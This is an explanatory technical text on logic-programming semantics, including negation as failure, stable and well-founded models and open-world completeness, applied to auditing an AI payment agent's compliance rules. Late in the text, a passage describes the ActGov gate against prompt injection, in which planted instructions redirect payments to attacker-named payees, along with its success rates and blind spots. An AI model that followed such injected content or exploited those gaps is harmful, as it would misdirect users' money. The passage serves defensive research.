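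Clark proved that his rule infers only negations that the completion entails. The completion also entails exactly the same positive atoms as the original rules, so adopting it doesn't change which violations can be derived. Jaffar, Lassez and Lloyd proved a converse in 1983. If the completion entails that a goal is false for all values, then any fair search, meaning one that never postpones a goal forever, will fail finitely.

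Prolog's search isn't fair, so the query runs forever if birch and delta own each other, as in the earlier cyclic example, and acme's holding is missing. If the author puts `sanctioned(P)` first in the violation rule, the search starts from acme, finds no holdings, and fails immediately.

### Conclusions that a new fact can reverse

If the clerk now enters `owns(acme,birch)`, the violation follows and the earlier "no violation" no longer does. Reasoning is nonmonotonic when adding a premise can remove a conclusion, which cannot happen with ordinary logical entailment.

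For rules without "not", which are monotonic, new records or rules can overturn only negative results. An auditor who reports a clean result should therefore keep a copy of the records and rules used, because the same query may give a different result a week later even if the logic was correct. A gate has to decide before later records arrive. If it lets delta's payment through on Monday and the registry extract arrives on Tuesday, the conclusion changes after the money has been sent.

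### "Not" inside a rule

Policy authors usually want to use negation as failure within rules too. Suppose a company keeps a list of cleared suppliers:

```
cleared(S) :- supplier(S), not sanctioned(S).

supplier(delta).    sanctioned(acme).
```

For the query `cleared(S)`, Prolog first sets S to delta. It then tries to prove `sanctioned(delta)`, fails, and reports that delta is cleared. Now suppose the author swaps the conditions:

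```
cleared(S) :- not sanctioned(S), supplier(S).
```

The engine reaches `not sanctioned(S)` before S has a value. It tries to prove `sanctioned(S)`, succeeds with S = acme, and so treats the negated condition as false. The query fails and no longer returns delta, although the two rules are logically equivalent. Because S is unset, the condition tests whether *nobody* is under sanctions. The query `cleared(delta)` would still succeed, because S has a value from the start.

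This problem is called floundering. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a textbook section on negation as failure, has an example with the same structure, in which the engine may miss the only correct answer if it tries to prove the negated goal too early.

In `cleared`, the error only withholds an approval. It is more serious in a violation rule such as `violation(S) :- not screened(S), paid(S)`. Once the company has screened one supplier, `screened(S)` succeeds, so Prolog returns no violations, however many unscreened suppliers the company has paid.

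Nilsson and Małuszyński avoid the error by defining the proof method so that a negated goal fails only if the inner goal succeeds without setting any variables. They report that most Prolog systems, and the 1995 ISO standard, omit this check. A simple precaution is to require every variable in a rule to appear in a positive condition. Both versions of `cleared` meet this requirement, however, so the engine must also postpone the negated condition until its variables have values. ErgoAI, a current system that Kifer and Swift (2026) describe in *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System*, soundly handles negated goals with unset variables.

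### Rules that depend on each other's failure

The gate for the payment agent needs a "not" of its own:

```
send(S,I) :- pay(S,I), not violation(S,I).
```

This rule is safe to evaluate because `violation` does not depend on `send`. The engine can derive every violation first and then work out which payments to send. A program is stratified if its predicates can be divided into layers so that each predicate's positive conditions come from its own layer or a lower one, and its negated conditions come only from lower ones. A tool can check this from the text of the rules. Apt, Blair and Walker proved in 1988 that the completion of a stratified program is always consistent, and that computing the layers from the bottom up gives the same model however one divides the program.

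The direction of a rule matters here, unlike in classical logic. "Release the payment if there is no hold" and "hold the payment if there is no release" are both classically equivalent to "release or hold". But if the records show neither, the first rule leads to a release and the second to a hold.

Trouble starts when a policy contains both, perhaps because finance wrote one and the legal department wrote the other:

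```
release(I) :- invoice(I,S), not hold(I).
hold(I)    :- invoice(I,S), not release(I).
```

The engine can prove that the agent should release i7 only if it fails to prove that the agent should hold i7. That failure in turn depends on proving that the agent should release i7, so the search never resolves the question. There are two main accounts of what circular rules like these mean.

Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed stable models in 1988. Their test starts with a guess about which atoms are true. It deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the guess contradicts, then removes the "not" conditions from the other rules. The remaining rules have no negation, so they have a least model, and the guess is stable if it equals that model. Guessing that `release(i7)` is true and `hold(i7)` is false deletes the second rule for i7 and turns the first into `release(i7) :- invoice(i7,delta)`.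 This yields `release(i7)` again, so the guess is stable. The opposite guess is stable for the same reason, so the policy has two acceptable readings.

Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf's well-founded model (1991) is always unique, but atoms in it can be undefined as well as true or false. It makes atoms false if they can only support one another. For example, if kim has authority only if lee does and lee only if kim does, neither has it. The completion would also allow both to have it. Atoms in a loop through "not", such as `release` and `hold`, are undefined. Nilsson and Małuszyński illustrate this with a game in which a player who can't move loses. If the players can move back and forth between two positions forever and neither can force a win, whether the player to move wins from either position is undefined, which corresponds to a draw.

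Stable-model and well-founded semantics can give an auditor different results. Suppose releasing i7 breaches one clause of a contract and holding it breaches another. Both stable models contain a breach, but in the well-founded model the breach is undefined. A gate that uses the well-founded model and blocks an action only if a violation is true would let the action through, so it should also block when a violation is undefined.

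Stable model semantics has the opposite weakness, because some programs have no stable model. Consider a policy that flags an invoice if nobody has reviewed it and counts flagging as a review. If nobody has otherwise reviewed an invoice, the policy must flag it, but the flag then counts as a review and removes the only support for flagging it. One such invoice leaves the entire rule base without a stable model and makes its completion contradictory too. The well-founded model leaves only the flag, the review and anything that depends on them undefined, so other queries get their usual answers. It is also easier to compute. For a fixed set of rules without nested terms, computing it takes polynomial time in the number of facts, while deciding whether a stable model exists is NP-complete even for rules without variables. Kifer and Swift give this lower complexity as an advantage of basing ErgoAI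 on the well-founded model, which they acknowledge is the weaker logic.

It is usually best for a company policy to avoid such loops. A stratified policy has exactly one stable model, which is also its well-founded model, so it doesn't matter which of the two is used.

### Recording that something is false

Negation as failure can't distinguish a supplier that somebody has screened and found clean from one that nobody has looked at. Explicit negation can. A rule author writes `-sanctioned(delta)` for the statement that delta is not under sanctions, and the engine accepts it only if it is a recorded fact or follows from a rule. The clearance rule then has two possible forms:

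```
cleared(S) :- supplier(S), not sanctioned(S).
cleared(S) :- supplier(S), -sanctioned(S).
```

A rule with the condition `not sanctioned(S)` clears every supplier missing from the sanctions list, while one with `-sanctioned(S)` clears only suppliers with a recorded negative result, such as a screening report. An author who trusts the sanctions list can add the rule `-sanctioned(S) :- supplier(S), not sanctioned(S)`, which treats a supplier's absence from the list as a negative result. This applies the closed-world assumption to a single predicate, in a line that an auditor can read and dispute.

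With explicit negation, people can also record both `sanctioned(delta)` and `-sanctioned(delta)`. The contradiction is a useful warning that one of the records is wrong, but the system needs a way to decide what to do until someone fixes the error.

### Missing records that block and missing records that permit

The effect of a missing record depends on how the author phrased the prohibition. Compare two policies for sending a payment:

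```
send(S,I) :- pay(S,I), countersigned(I).
send(S,I) :- pay(S,I), not sanctioned(S).
```

The first means "deny unless countersigned" and the second "allow unless known to be sanctioned".

| Error in the records | Deny unless countersigned | Allow unless known to be sanctioned |
|---|---|---|
| A true record is missing | Blocks a legitimate payment | Pays a sanctioned supplier |
| Someone adds a false record | Sends a payment nobody countersigned | Blocks a legitimate payment |

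A supplier can evade the first policy by forging a countersignature. Evading the second will often be easier, because the supplier only has to keep a fact out of the records.

In a longer stratified policy, the effect of losing a fact depends on how many "nots" lie between the fact and the permission. If the number is even, including zero, losing the fact can only remove the permission, and if it is odd, losing the fact can only grant it. Suppose the company exempts licensed suppliers by changing `not sanctioned(S)` to `not blocked(S)` and adding the rule `blocked(S) :- sanctioned(S), not licensed(S)`. A sanctions record is then one "not" away from `send`, so losing it can grant the permission, while a licence record is two away, so losing it can remove the permission. Losing a fact that reaches the permission by several routes can have either effect.

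In the payment agent's gate, facts about ownership and sanctions affect `send` only through `not violation(S,I)`, so the gate permits a payment when those facts are missing. Ownership data comes from outside registries, so the gate is most permissive where the company has the least control over its data.

One remedy is to add a positive condition, such as `ownership_report(S)`, so that a supplier nobody has investigated receives no payment. But honest suppliers must then wait until somebody files the report, and the report may still be incomplete, since a clerk could omit acme's holding.

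### Permission by silence and permission by rule

An action has weak permission if the rules don't entail a prohibition against it, and explicit permission if some rule grants it. The difference matters most for actions the policy's author never considered. Suppose the payment agent gains access to a tool that changes a supplier's bank details, and no rule covers it. A gate that blocks only derived violations will let the agent use the tool, while a gate that requires explicit permission will block it.

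Eiter, Subrahmanian and Pick built the second approach into a framework for agents written as logic programs in 1999. Dix, Nanni and Subrahmanian (2008), in *Probabilistic Agent Programs*, summarise it before extending it to uncertain information. The rules of such a program assign actions five statuses: permitted, forbidden, obliged, waived (meaning that the obligation to perform the action no longer holds) and done. A status set is a collection of these assignments for particular actions, such as "paying delta for i7 is permitted". An acceptable set must satisfy these conditions for every action:

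- No action is both permitted and forbidden.
- No action is both obliged and waived.
- The agent can carry out every permitted action in its current state.
- The agent does every obliged action.
- Every action the agent does is permitted.

The first three are consistency conditions and the last two are closure conditions. It follows that an obliged action is permitted and that the agent never does a forbidden action or acts without permission. The set must also contain everything the program's rules derive, respect any limits on which actions the agent may perform at the same time, and lead to a state that satisfies the agent's integrity constraints. A set that meets all these requirements is feasible.

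A feasible status set can include permissions that no rule supports. If a program has no rules, for example, a set in which changing bank details is both permitted and done can be feasible, because nothing contradicts it. The framework therefore defines a "rational" status set as a feasible one with no smaller set inside it that also meets the conditions on rules, consistency and closure. This removes the unsupported permission, since the empty set also meets those conditions. For programs with "not", Dix and colleagues give a stricter version that deletes rules and conditions in the same way as the stable-model test. Requiring explicit permission thus relies on a closed-world step, in which an action without a derived permission counts as not permitted.

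In this framework, a rule that obliges an agent to act takes effect only if the agent can carry out the action. If a rule requires the agent to report a suspicious payment but a record needed for the report is missing, the rule doesn't apply, and the status set shows no unfulfilled duty. An auditor needs a separate query to find such cases.

Requiring explicit permission also doesn't protect against the missing ownership record. A manager has approved i7, so a rule that permits approved payments still applies, and without `owns(acme,birch)` no prohibition follows. The requirement helps with actions that the author overlooked, but the author did consider this one.

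### When a permission and a prohibition both follow

Suppose all eleven lines are restored, and one rule permits paying approved invoices while another forbids paying suppliers controlled by a sanctioned party. Both rules apply to delta's invoice, so no status set is feasible under the consistency conditions. Because a status set covers all the agent's actions, the conflict also affects payments to unrelated suppliers. A working system needs a way to settle such conflicts.

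The simplest is to let denial win:

```
send(S,I) :- permitted(S,I), not forbidden(S,I).
```

The rule is stratified as long as `forbidden` doesn't depend on `send`, and the order of the permissions and prohibitions doesn't matter. But no permission can override a prohibition. If the government licenses payments to delta, the author has to add `not licensed(S)` to the rule for `forbidden`, and large policies can accumulate many such exceptions.

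Priorities between rules avoid this. In ErgoAI, an author can tag rules, declare that two tags oppose each other and specify which one overrides the other. In Kifer and Swift's example, a default rule concludes that everyone believes a virus has low potency, and a second rule concludes that people who publicly call for school closures believe it has high potency. Both rules apply to a man who has called for closures. Because the author declared that the second rule overrides the default, the system concludes only that he believes the virus has high potency. A licensing rule could override a sanctions rule in the same way. ErgoAI also lets authors choose between several theories of how rules defeat one another, and the choice can differ between modules, so an auditor needs to know which theory was active as well as which rules were.

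Neither method helps if a missing fact prevents the prohibition from being derived, because then there is no conflict to settle. Nor does either method resolve an obligation to take the forbidden action. If a contract obliges the company to pay delta, letting denial take precedence stops the payment but leaves the obligation in place, and the status-set conditions require the agent to do every obliged action. An added rule can waive the obligation whenever the payment is forbidden, but no action can be both obliged and waived, so the rule that creates the obligation must also require that no waiver applies.

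## Theory: checking every possible set of facts

When a company first switches on the payment agent, the agent has five rules, perhaps a sanctions list, and no invoices. A violation query would find nothing, however bad the rules were. Before deployment, an auditor therefore needs to know whether any set of facts the records could later contain would produce a violation.

The rules are unsafe if they entail a forbidden action under even one permitted set of facts. To show that they are safe, the auditor has to cover every permitted set, and there are far too many to test one by one. Even with only the five constants in the running example, clerks could record 85 different facts, which gives 2⁸⁵ (about 4 × 10²⁵) possible sets.

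### The largest set of facts

Rules without "not" are monotonic, meaning that adding a fact never removes a conclusion. If no violation follows from the largest set of facts that could be recorded, none follows from any subset of it, so one query can replace all 4 × 10²⁵ queries.

New suppliers will bring new constants, so the largest set seems to have no limit. Shmueli (1993), in *Equivalence of Datalog Queries Is Undecidable*, shows why this doesn't matter for Datalog rules without "not". Such rules can't distinguish between constants that they don't mention, so if a proof of a violation uses unfamiliar constants, replacing them all with one stand-in leaves every step valid. The payment agent's rules mention no constants, so five facts are enough for the test:

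```
invoice(a,a).  signed(a,a).  manager(a).  owns(a,a).  sanctioned(a).
```

The engine derives `approved(a)`, `pay(a,a)`, `controls(a,a)` and finally `violation(a,a)` from these facts, so the rules allow a violation. The facts are absurd because `a` is an invoice, a manager and a company at once. But giving each role its own name produces a realistic case, in which a sanctioned company owns a supplier and a manager signs the supplier's invoice.

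For the check to find no violation, the company has to tighten the rules or limit the facts. Suppose it does both by adding the condition `vetted(S)` to the rule for `pay` and only ever vetting elm, a charity that nobody can own. The records may contain anything except a second `vetted` fact or a fact of the form `owns(X,elm)`. If `other` stands in for everything except elm, the largest permitted set has 15 facts. The agent pays elm, but nobody controls elm, because every chain of ownership leading to elm would end in a forbidden fact. No violation follows from the 15 facts, so none follows from any permitted records, however many companies they mention.

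However, the 15 facts include `sanctioned(elm)`, so the audit covered a case in which the agent pays a sanctioned charity. It found no violation because the violation rule still misses suppliers that are themselves under sanctions.

### How one negated condition breaks the shortcut

Suppose the company goes back to the original rules and exempts parents that hold a government licence:

```
violation(S,I) :- pay(S,I), controls(P,S), sanctioned(P), not licensed(P).
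```

The largest set of facts now includes a licence for every company, so no violation follows from it. But a violation does follow from the six original facts, which include no licences. Checking only the largest set can therefore no longer rule out violations in its subsets.

Here the auditor can still find a worst case by including every possible fact except licences. That stops working if another rule allows an action only when a company has a licence. Suppose the rule for `pay` requires the supplier to have one. If every company is licensed, there are no violations, and if none is, there are no payments. A violation requires a mixture, with delta licensed and acme unlicensed. A single stand-in for all companies would miss it, because it can't be both licensed and unlicensed.

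The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any set of facts gives a query an answer. For Datalog without "not", the problem is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right answer. *Static analysis in datalog extensions* (Halevy, Mumick and colleagues, 2001) proves that the problem stays decidable with stratified negation if "not" applies only to recorded predicates, as in `not licensed(P)`, or if every recorded predicate has only one argument. It also proves that the problem is undecidable for programs that combine stratified negation with a "not equal" test, even if every derived predicate has one argument.

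Neither positive result covers the gate, because its condition `not violation(S,I)` negates a derived predicate and ownership facts have two arguments. A person can still see that the gate never sends a payment for which it has derived a violation.

Policies with spending limits need arithmetic, which adds another difficulty. Cuenca Grau, Horrocks and colleagues report in *Limit Datalog* that reasoning is undecidable for Datalog with stratified negation and whole-number arithmetic. They make it decidable by restricting the language so that derived predicates keep only the largest or smallest value of a number, and by placing a condition on multiplication.

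### Comparing two policies

When a company rewrites a policy, it may want to know whether the new rules could ever permit a payment that the old ones would not. Database theorists call this containment: one query contains another if it returns all of the other's answers on every set of facts. It is the satisfiability problem for a rule with one "not":

```
newly_permitted(S,I) :- new_pay(S,I), not old_pay(S,I).
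```

Shmueli proved that containment is undecidable for recursive Datalog programs. His proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules that generate strings of symbols. In simplified form, he represents the string "ab" as a chain of two facts, `link(c0,a,c1)` and `link(c1,b,c2)`. If the grammar can rewrite the symbol R as "ab", the Datalog program gets the rule `r(X,Z) :- link(X,a,Y), link(Y,b,Z)`. The program then finds the chains that spell strings the grammar generates. One program contains another exactly when its grammar generates every string the other's grammar generates, and no algorithm can decide that for all pairs of grammars.

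A corollary, which Shmueli credits to Gaifman, is that no algorithm can always determine whether deleting one condition from a rule would leave the program's answers unchanged on every set of facts. Someone who removes a seemingly redundant condition from a recursive policy may therefore have no automatic way to confirm that it was redundant.

The comparison is easier if the old policy is a finite list of rules without recursion or "not". An algorithm can always decide whether a recursive program stays within such a list, but Barceló, Romero and Vardi describe the complexity as prohibitive in *Does Query Evaluation Tractability Help Query Containment?*. The problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, so the worst-case time grows as an exponential of an exponential, though small policies may still be manageable.

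### When actions create new permissions

The examples so far fixed the permitted facts in advance. On a real computer, users and agents can create files and grant each other access, so the possible facts depend on what they do. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled this with a table of the rights that each subject, such as a running program, has over each object, such as a file. A command checks that certain rights are in the table and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give another subject the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

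No algorithm can decide for every such system whether a right can leak. The proof constructs commands that imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A chain of subjects, one per cell and each owning the next, represents the machine's tape. Each subject has a right over itself that represents the symbol in its cell, and the subject at the machine's current position has another that represents the machine's state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and some commands create subjects to lengthen the tape. The right that represents the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, which no algorithm can predict for every machine.

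If no command can create subjects or objects, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponential time. It is also decidable if each command performs only one operation, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic, since even creating a file and making somebody its owner takes two operations. They stressed that a designer may still prove a particular system safe, or find an algorithm for a useful class of systems.

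### Saying which records may change

Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005) later found such a class in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, which studies trust management, where several parties jointly decide who has access by defining roles and delegating decisions to each other. They allow only four forms of policy statement, each of which translates into a Datalog rule without "not". The auditor specifies which roles may gain statements and which may lose them. Harrison and colleagues had suggested removing trusted subjects from the table before looking for leaks. Li and colleagues object that this can hide dangers, because an untrusted user might run a command that relies on a trusted subject's rights, and deleting the subject removes that command from the analysis.

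In their example, a company gives access to its managers and to any employee to whom a manager delegates it. Alice is a manager, Bob and Carl are programmers, and Alice has delegated access to Bob. The access rules are fixed. The personnel department may appoint managers but not remove them, and Alice may change her delegations.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Could Eve, who is an outsider, get access? | Yes | The company could appoint her as a manager |
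| Will Alice always have access? | Yes | She remains a manager |
| Will only Alice and Bob ever have access? | No | Alice could delegate to Carl |
| Will everyone with access always be an employee? | Yes | Managers count as employees, and delegation reaches only employees |

To answer the questions about Eve and about Alice and Bob, the method simulates the largest possible policy. It lets every role that can grow include everyone, with one stand-in for all unknown people. To check that Alice keeps her access, the method removes every statement that someone could withdraw, which leaves the smallest possible policy. In both cases, the worst-case running time grows with the cube of the policy's size.

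The question about employees is harder because a new statement can add people to either group. For the simplest version of the language, it can be answered in polynomial time even in the worst case. It becomes coNP-complete if roles can be intersections of other roles, and PSPACE-complete if a role can instead include whoever its members choose. Li and colleagues still consider the employee question more natural, since a company can ask about Eve only if it knows its enemies by name. They say their problems are decidable mainly because their statements take fixed forms, whereas Harrison and colleagues allowed arbitrary commands.

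### Searching for the missing facts

After a company deploys its agent, an auditor may want to know which gaps in the current records could be hiding a violation. Abduction searches for facts that would make a chosen conclusion derivable if added to the rule base. The auditor lists the predicates whose records may be incomplete. When a goal on one of these predicates matches no recorded fact, the engine assumes the goal is true and continues.

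Suppose `owns(acme,birch)` is missing from the original rule base, and the records of ownership and sanctions may both have gaps. Any one of three facts would make `violation(delta,i7)` follow:

- `sanctioned(birch)`
- `owns(acme,delta)`
- `owns(acme,birch)`

Longer explanations are also possible, such as acme owning an unrecorded company that owns birch. The auditor can rule out explanations by adding constraints. If the sanctions list is complete, birch is not under sanctions. If delta's full shareholder register lists only birch, acme has no direct stake in delta. Every remaining explanation includes a fact about who owns birch, so the auditor should ask for birch's register next. The search gives no evidence that acme owns birch.

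An auditor can use abduction to address the pre-deployment question by starting with no recorded facts and treating every recorded predicate as incomplete. Any explanation is then a set of facts that leads to a violation. But if no explanation exists, a simple search may try longer and longer chains of unknown companies and never stop.

### A finite vocabulary and a constraint solver

A policy avoids this problem if it describes each action with a fixed list of features, each with finitely many values. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy in a gate against prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The gate describes each proposed tool call with a set of records. One record gives the source of an argument, such as a payee's account number, and has six possible values, including "explicit user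 target", "untrusted injected content" and "unknown". Ordinary code fills in most records, but a language model fills in a few that require understanding text, including this one.

The policy has three layers. Task permissions limit the agent to the tools and resources needed for the user's request. Hard invariants forbid certain actions in every task, and procedural obligations require a further step, such as approval, in doubtful cases. A language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and examples of attacks, and people review them.

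Before deployment, the constraint solver Z3 searches for a combination of record values and a decision that fits the policy but breaks a stated safety requirement. Suppose the requirement is that no payment goes to a payee named in injected content, but a draft rule blocks such payees only for high-risk actions. The solver could return a payment with an injected payee, a "high-risk" value of false and the decision "allow". The policy writer can use that example to fix the rule. If the solver proves that no such combination exists for any requirement, the policy can go into use. The search is decidable because there are finitely many combinations, and "not" needs no special handling because every record has a definite value. Amazon also uses solvers to analyse cloud access policies.

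Zhang and colleagues tested the gate with four language models on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. They used half of the attack cases to develop the policies and the other half for testing. Without a defence, between 3.1% and 11.1% of attacks succeeded. With the gate, none succeeded on AgentDojo and at most 0.7% did on AgentDyn. The results for one model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, show what this cost:

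| Test and policy | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, no defence | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn, policy developed on AgentDyn | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn, policy developed on AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, no defence | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo, policy developed on AgentDojo | 75.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, policy developed on AgentDyn | 22.4% | 0% |

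The policies blocked most of the legitimate work in an unfamiliar setting. The solver can prove that a policy allows no forbidden actions even when the policy blocks almost everything, so its approval doesn't show that the policy is usable.

On AgentDyn, about two of the 280 test attacks (0.7%) succeeded against a policy that had passed the solver's checks. The proof covers only the stated requirements and combinations of record values, so these attacks don't contradict it. The language model might label an injected account number as the user's own, and the gate would then correctly apply its rules to a false record. An attack might also cause harm that no requirement covers.

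The choice of records limits what the solver can check. The published list has no record of who owns a payee, so without adding one, nobody could state a ban on paying a sanctioned company's subsidiary, and the solver could not detect such a payment. The author also has to specify which combinations of values are possible. Including impossible combinations produces false alarms, while excluding a possible one may hide a real violation.

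The guarantee also depends on the environment. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's original instruction is trustworthy, that attackers can't alter the gate or its policy, and that no action takes effect without passing through the gate. The proof about elm holds only if nobody can own the charity. If its legal form changed and a sanctioned company bought it, the records would fall outside the permitted range, and the analysis would have to be run again.

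## Theory: reasoning when records may be incomplete

Before deployment, an auditor has to consider every set of facts that the records could contain. Once the agent is running, the auditor only needs to consider the sets that include the facts already recorded.

### Three verdicts

A completion of the records is a set of facts that contains every recorded fact, may contain others, and does not conflict with anything known to be false. Applying the rules to a completion makes every ground atom either true or false. Under the open-world reading, a statement then gets one of three verdicts:

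- entailed, if it is true in every completion
- refuted, if it is false in every completion
- unknown, if it is true in some completions and false in others

The payment agent's rules contain no "not", so adding facts never removes a conclusion. Since the records themselves are the smallest completion, an atom is entailed in this sense exactly when the engine can derive it. Refutation also relies on Clark's assumption that the rules fully define the predicates in their conclusions, while the predicates that clerks record, such as `owns`, stay open.

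When `owns(acme,birch)` is again missing, a violation follows in some completions, such as those that include acme's stake in birch, but not in others. So `violation(delta,i7)` is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, it would be false. The payment, `pay(delta,i7)`, is entailed.

Under the open reading, however, all 157 atoms that the closed-world assumption would make false are unknown, even `manager(i7)`. The open reading can never give the answer "no", which *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes as a severe shortcoming. A gate that paid suppliers only after proving there was no violation would never pay any of them.

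### A conclusion that holds by cases

Under open-world reasoning, records can also entail conclusions that a search for a derivation would miss. *Efficient Description Logic Reasoning in Prolog* (Lukácsy and Szeredi, 2009) illustrates this with a well-known example from Greek myth. Iocaste has two sons, Oedipus and Polyneikes. Polyneikes is also Oedipus's son, and he has a son named Thersandros. Oedipus is a patricide, meaning he killed his father, and Thersandros is not. The records contain nothing about whether Polyneikes is a patricide. Does Iocaste have a child who is a patricide and who has a child who is not?

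If Polyneikes is a patricide, then he is such a child, because his son Thersandros is not one. If Polyneikes is not a patricide, then Oedipus is such a child, because his son Polyneikes is not one. The answer is therefore yes in every completion, although the records don't show which child it is.

A direct translation into Prolog misses this:

```
answer(X) :- child(X,Y), patricide(Y), child(Y,Z), -patricide(Z).
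```

The minus sign is explicit negation. If Y = Oedipus, the engine therefore needs a record that Polyneikes is not a patricide. If Y = Polyneikes, it needs a record that he is one. It has neither record, so the query fails.

Replacing `-patricide(Z)` with `not patricide(Z)` makes the query succeed, but only because the engine now assumes that Polyneikes is not a patricide. The same program gives a wrong answer on other records. If a woman's only child is a patricide and the records don't show whether her only grandchild is one, the program returns "yes" when the correct answer is "unknown".

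Lukácsy and Szeredi give a correct Prolog program, which in effect runs a proof by contradiction. Suppose Iocaste has no such child. Then if a son of hers is a patricide, all his children must be too. Oedipus is a patricide, so Polyneikes must be one, and therefore so must Thersandros, which contradicts the records. A helper predicate follows this chain for any number of steps, but it may need tabling if the records contain a cycle.

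An audit can have the same problem. Suppose a domestic supplier must provide a tax certificate and a foreign one must provide a customs declaration, and the supplier delta has confirmed that it has neither. If nobody recorded where delta is based, paying it breaks the policy in every completion. A Prolog query would still find no violation, because it can't prove either that delta is domestic or that it is foreign.

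### Declaring part of the records complete

Most organisations have complete records of some things and patchy records of others. *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, Golden and Weld, 1997) addresses this problem for software agents that plan their own actions. An agent working on a large computer network can't know about every file, but it can learn everything in one directory by listing it. The paper's local closed-world statements record this kind of knowledge, for example that the agent knows every PostScript file in a certain directory. If a PostScript file is not on the agent's list, the agent can conclude that the file isn't in that directory, though it might be in another.

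Their inference method is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes leaves a statement unknown when the declarations would settle it. This is the safer error for an audit, because it leads to an unnecessary enquiry rather than a false clearance. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, by Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, later presented a sound, complete and tractable method that covers the earlier one. Database researchers developed the idea in parallel. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* lists work by Motro (1989) and Levy (1996) among the other formal versions.

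Razniewski and colleagues define a completeness assertion using a pattern with wildcards. The assertion holds if the recorded facts that match the pattern are exactly the true facts that match it. For the shareholders of birch, the declaration is:

```
complete: owns(*,birch)
```

This declaration means that every true fact of the form `owns(X,birch)` is in the records. The table shows what happens to `violation(delta,i7)` as such declarations close the gaps that abduction found, one at a time, while acme's stake is still missing from the records.

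| Declared complete | Verdict | Remaining way for a violation to be true |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | unknown | any of those below, or sanctions on birch |
| `sanctioned(*)` | unknown | acme owns part of delta or of birch, directly or through others |
| also `owns(*,delta)` | unknown | acme owns part of birch, directly or through others |
| also `owns(*,birch)` | refuted | none |

The last declaration changes the verdict from unknown to refuted. The records list no owner of birch, so birch has none. Birch is then the only company that controls delta, and it is not under sanctions.

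If the clerk forgot to enter acme's stake, the declaration is false and the money still goes to delta. But the declaration improves on the closed-world assumption because somebody had to make a specific claim about birch's shareholders, and an auditor can ask who made it, when, and based on which document. The company also didn't have to claim anything about the owners of companies unconnected to delta.

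Counting can expose a false declaration that records are complete. Razniewski and colleagues use the term "cardinality assertion" for a statement of how many facts match a pattern. If the official register shows that birch has two shareholders and the company's records list none, the records are incomplete.

Some methods also guess automatically which records are complete. The partial completeness assumption treats a subject's recorded values for a property as complete if there is at least one. Applied to shareholders, it would treat delta's list as complete because birch is on it, and leave birch's list open because it is empty. According to the survey, such guesses work very well for properties like birthplace, which have one or a few values per person. A method that combined several signals scored between 90% and 100% on a standard accuracy measure (F1) for nine of ten properties. The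 exception was spouses, because it was still hard to predict whether a person had more than those recorded. Shareholders seem closer to spouses than to birthplaces, since a company can have any number and may not want to disclose them all.

A declaration also needs a clear definition of the relation. Razniewski and colleagues note that nobody can list all of Albert Einstein's hobbies, because it is unclear whether eating chocolate counts as one. "Owns" is also unclear until the company decides whether it includes a 1% stake, or shares that a lawyer holds on acme's behalf. Declarations can also go out of date, for example if birch issues new shares the day after somebody checks its register.

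### The computational cost of mixing open and closed predicates

For the payment agent, reaching one of the three verdicts takes little more computation than an ordinary query. An engine first runs the violation query on the records as they stand. If the query succeeds, the violation is entailed. If it fails, the engine runs it again on the largest completion that the declarations allow, using one stand-in for all unknown companies. If this second run fails, the violation is refuted, and if it succeeds, the verdict is unknown. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, a paper on when an AI system may rely on a message, prove a related result for knowledge fixed only between a lower and an upper bound.

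Reasoning takes more computation when rules can imply that something exists without naming it. Description logics, a family of languages for writing ontologies, allow such rules. Suppose an ontology includes the rule that every company has an owner on a certain register, and the register is closed and lists only acme and another company, gale. One of them must then own birch. If both are under sanctions, a sanctioned party controls delta in every completion, although the engine can't derive which one. As with Iocaste, the proof is by cases. With ten companies of unknown ownership and two possible owners for each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the number doubles with every further company.

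Lutz, Seylan and Wolter (2018), in *The Data Complexity of Ontology-Mediated Queries with Closed Predicates*, studied how much harder it is to answer queries over an ontology when some predicates are closed. A closed predicate covers exactly what the data list, while an open predicate may cover more. They used two deliberately simple description logics, DL-Lite and EL. If all predicates are open, an engine can rewrite a query over a DL-Lite ontology as an ordinary database query, and it can answer one over an EL ontology in polynomial time. Once some predicates are closed, the problem becomes coNP-complete for some ontologies, so no polynomial method exists for them unless P = NP. These results treat the ontology and the query as fixed while the data grow. If all three can grow, the problem is complete for 2EXPTIME.

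Lutz and colleagues also proved that in these two logics, for each ontology and choice of closed predicates, either all queries of the usual kind are easy or some are coNP-hard. A polynomial-time test can determine which case holds. But the easy cases are those in which closing the predicates never changes an answer, unless the data contradict the ontology.

The prospects are better for a single query. For a common version of DL-Lite, an engine can always answer a query by running an ordinary database query if the original query returns the value of every variable and the ontology never places an open relation inside a closed one. In the example, "which sanctioned company owns birch?" meets the condition on queries but has no certain answer, so an auditor who asks only this question would miss the violation. "Does any sanctioned company own birch?" has the certain answer yes, but the guarantee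 does not cover it because it does not return the owner's name.

### Putting a probability on an unrecorded fact

The verdict "unknown" applies both to a likely gap in the ownership records and to the absurd possibility that an invoice is a manager. Probabilities can distinguish the two cases. A probabilistic database gives each recorded fact a probability, usually treats the facts as independent, and gives every unrecorded fact a probability of zero.

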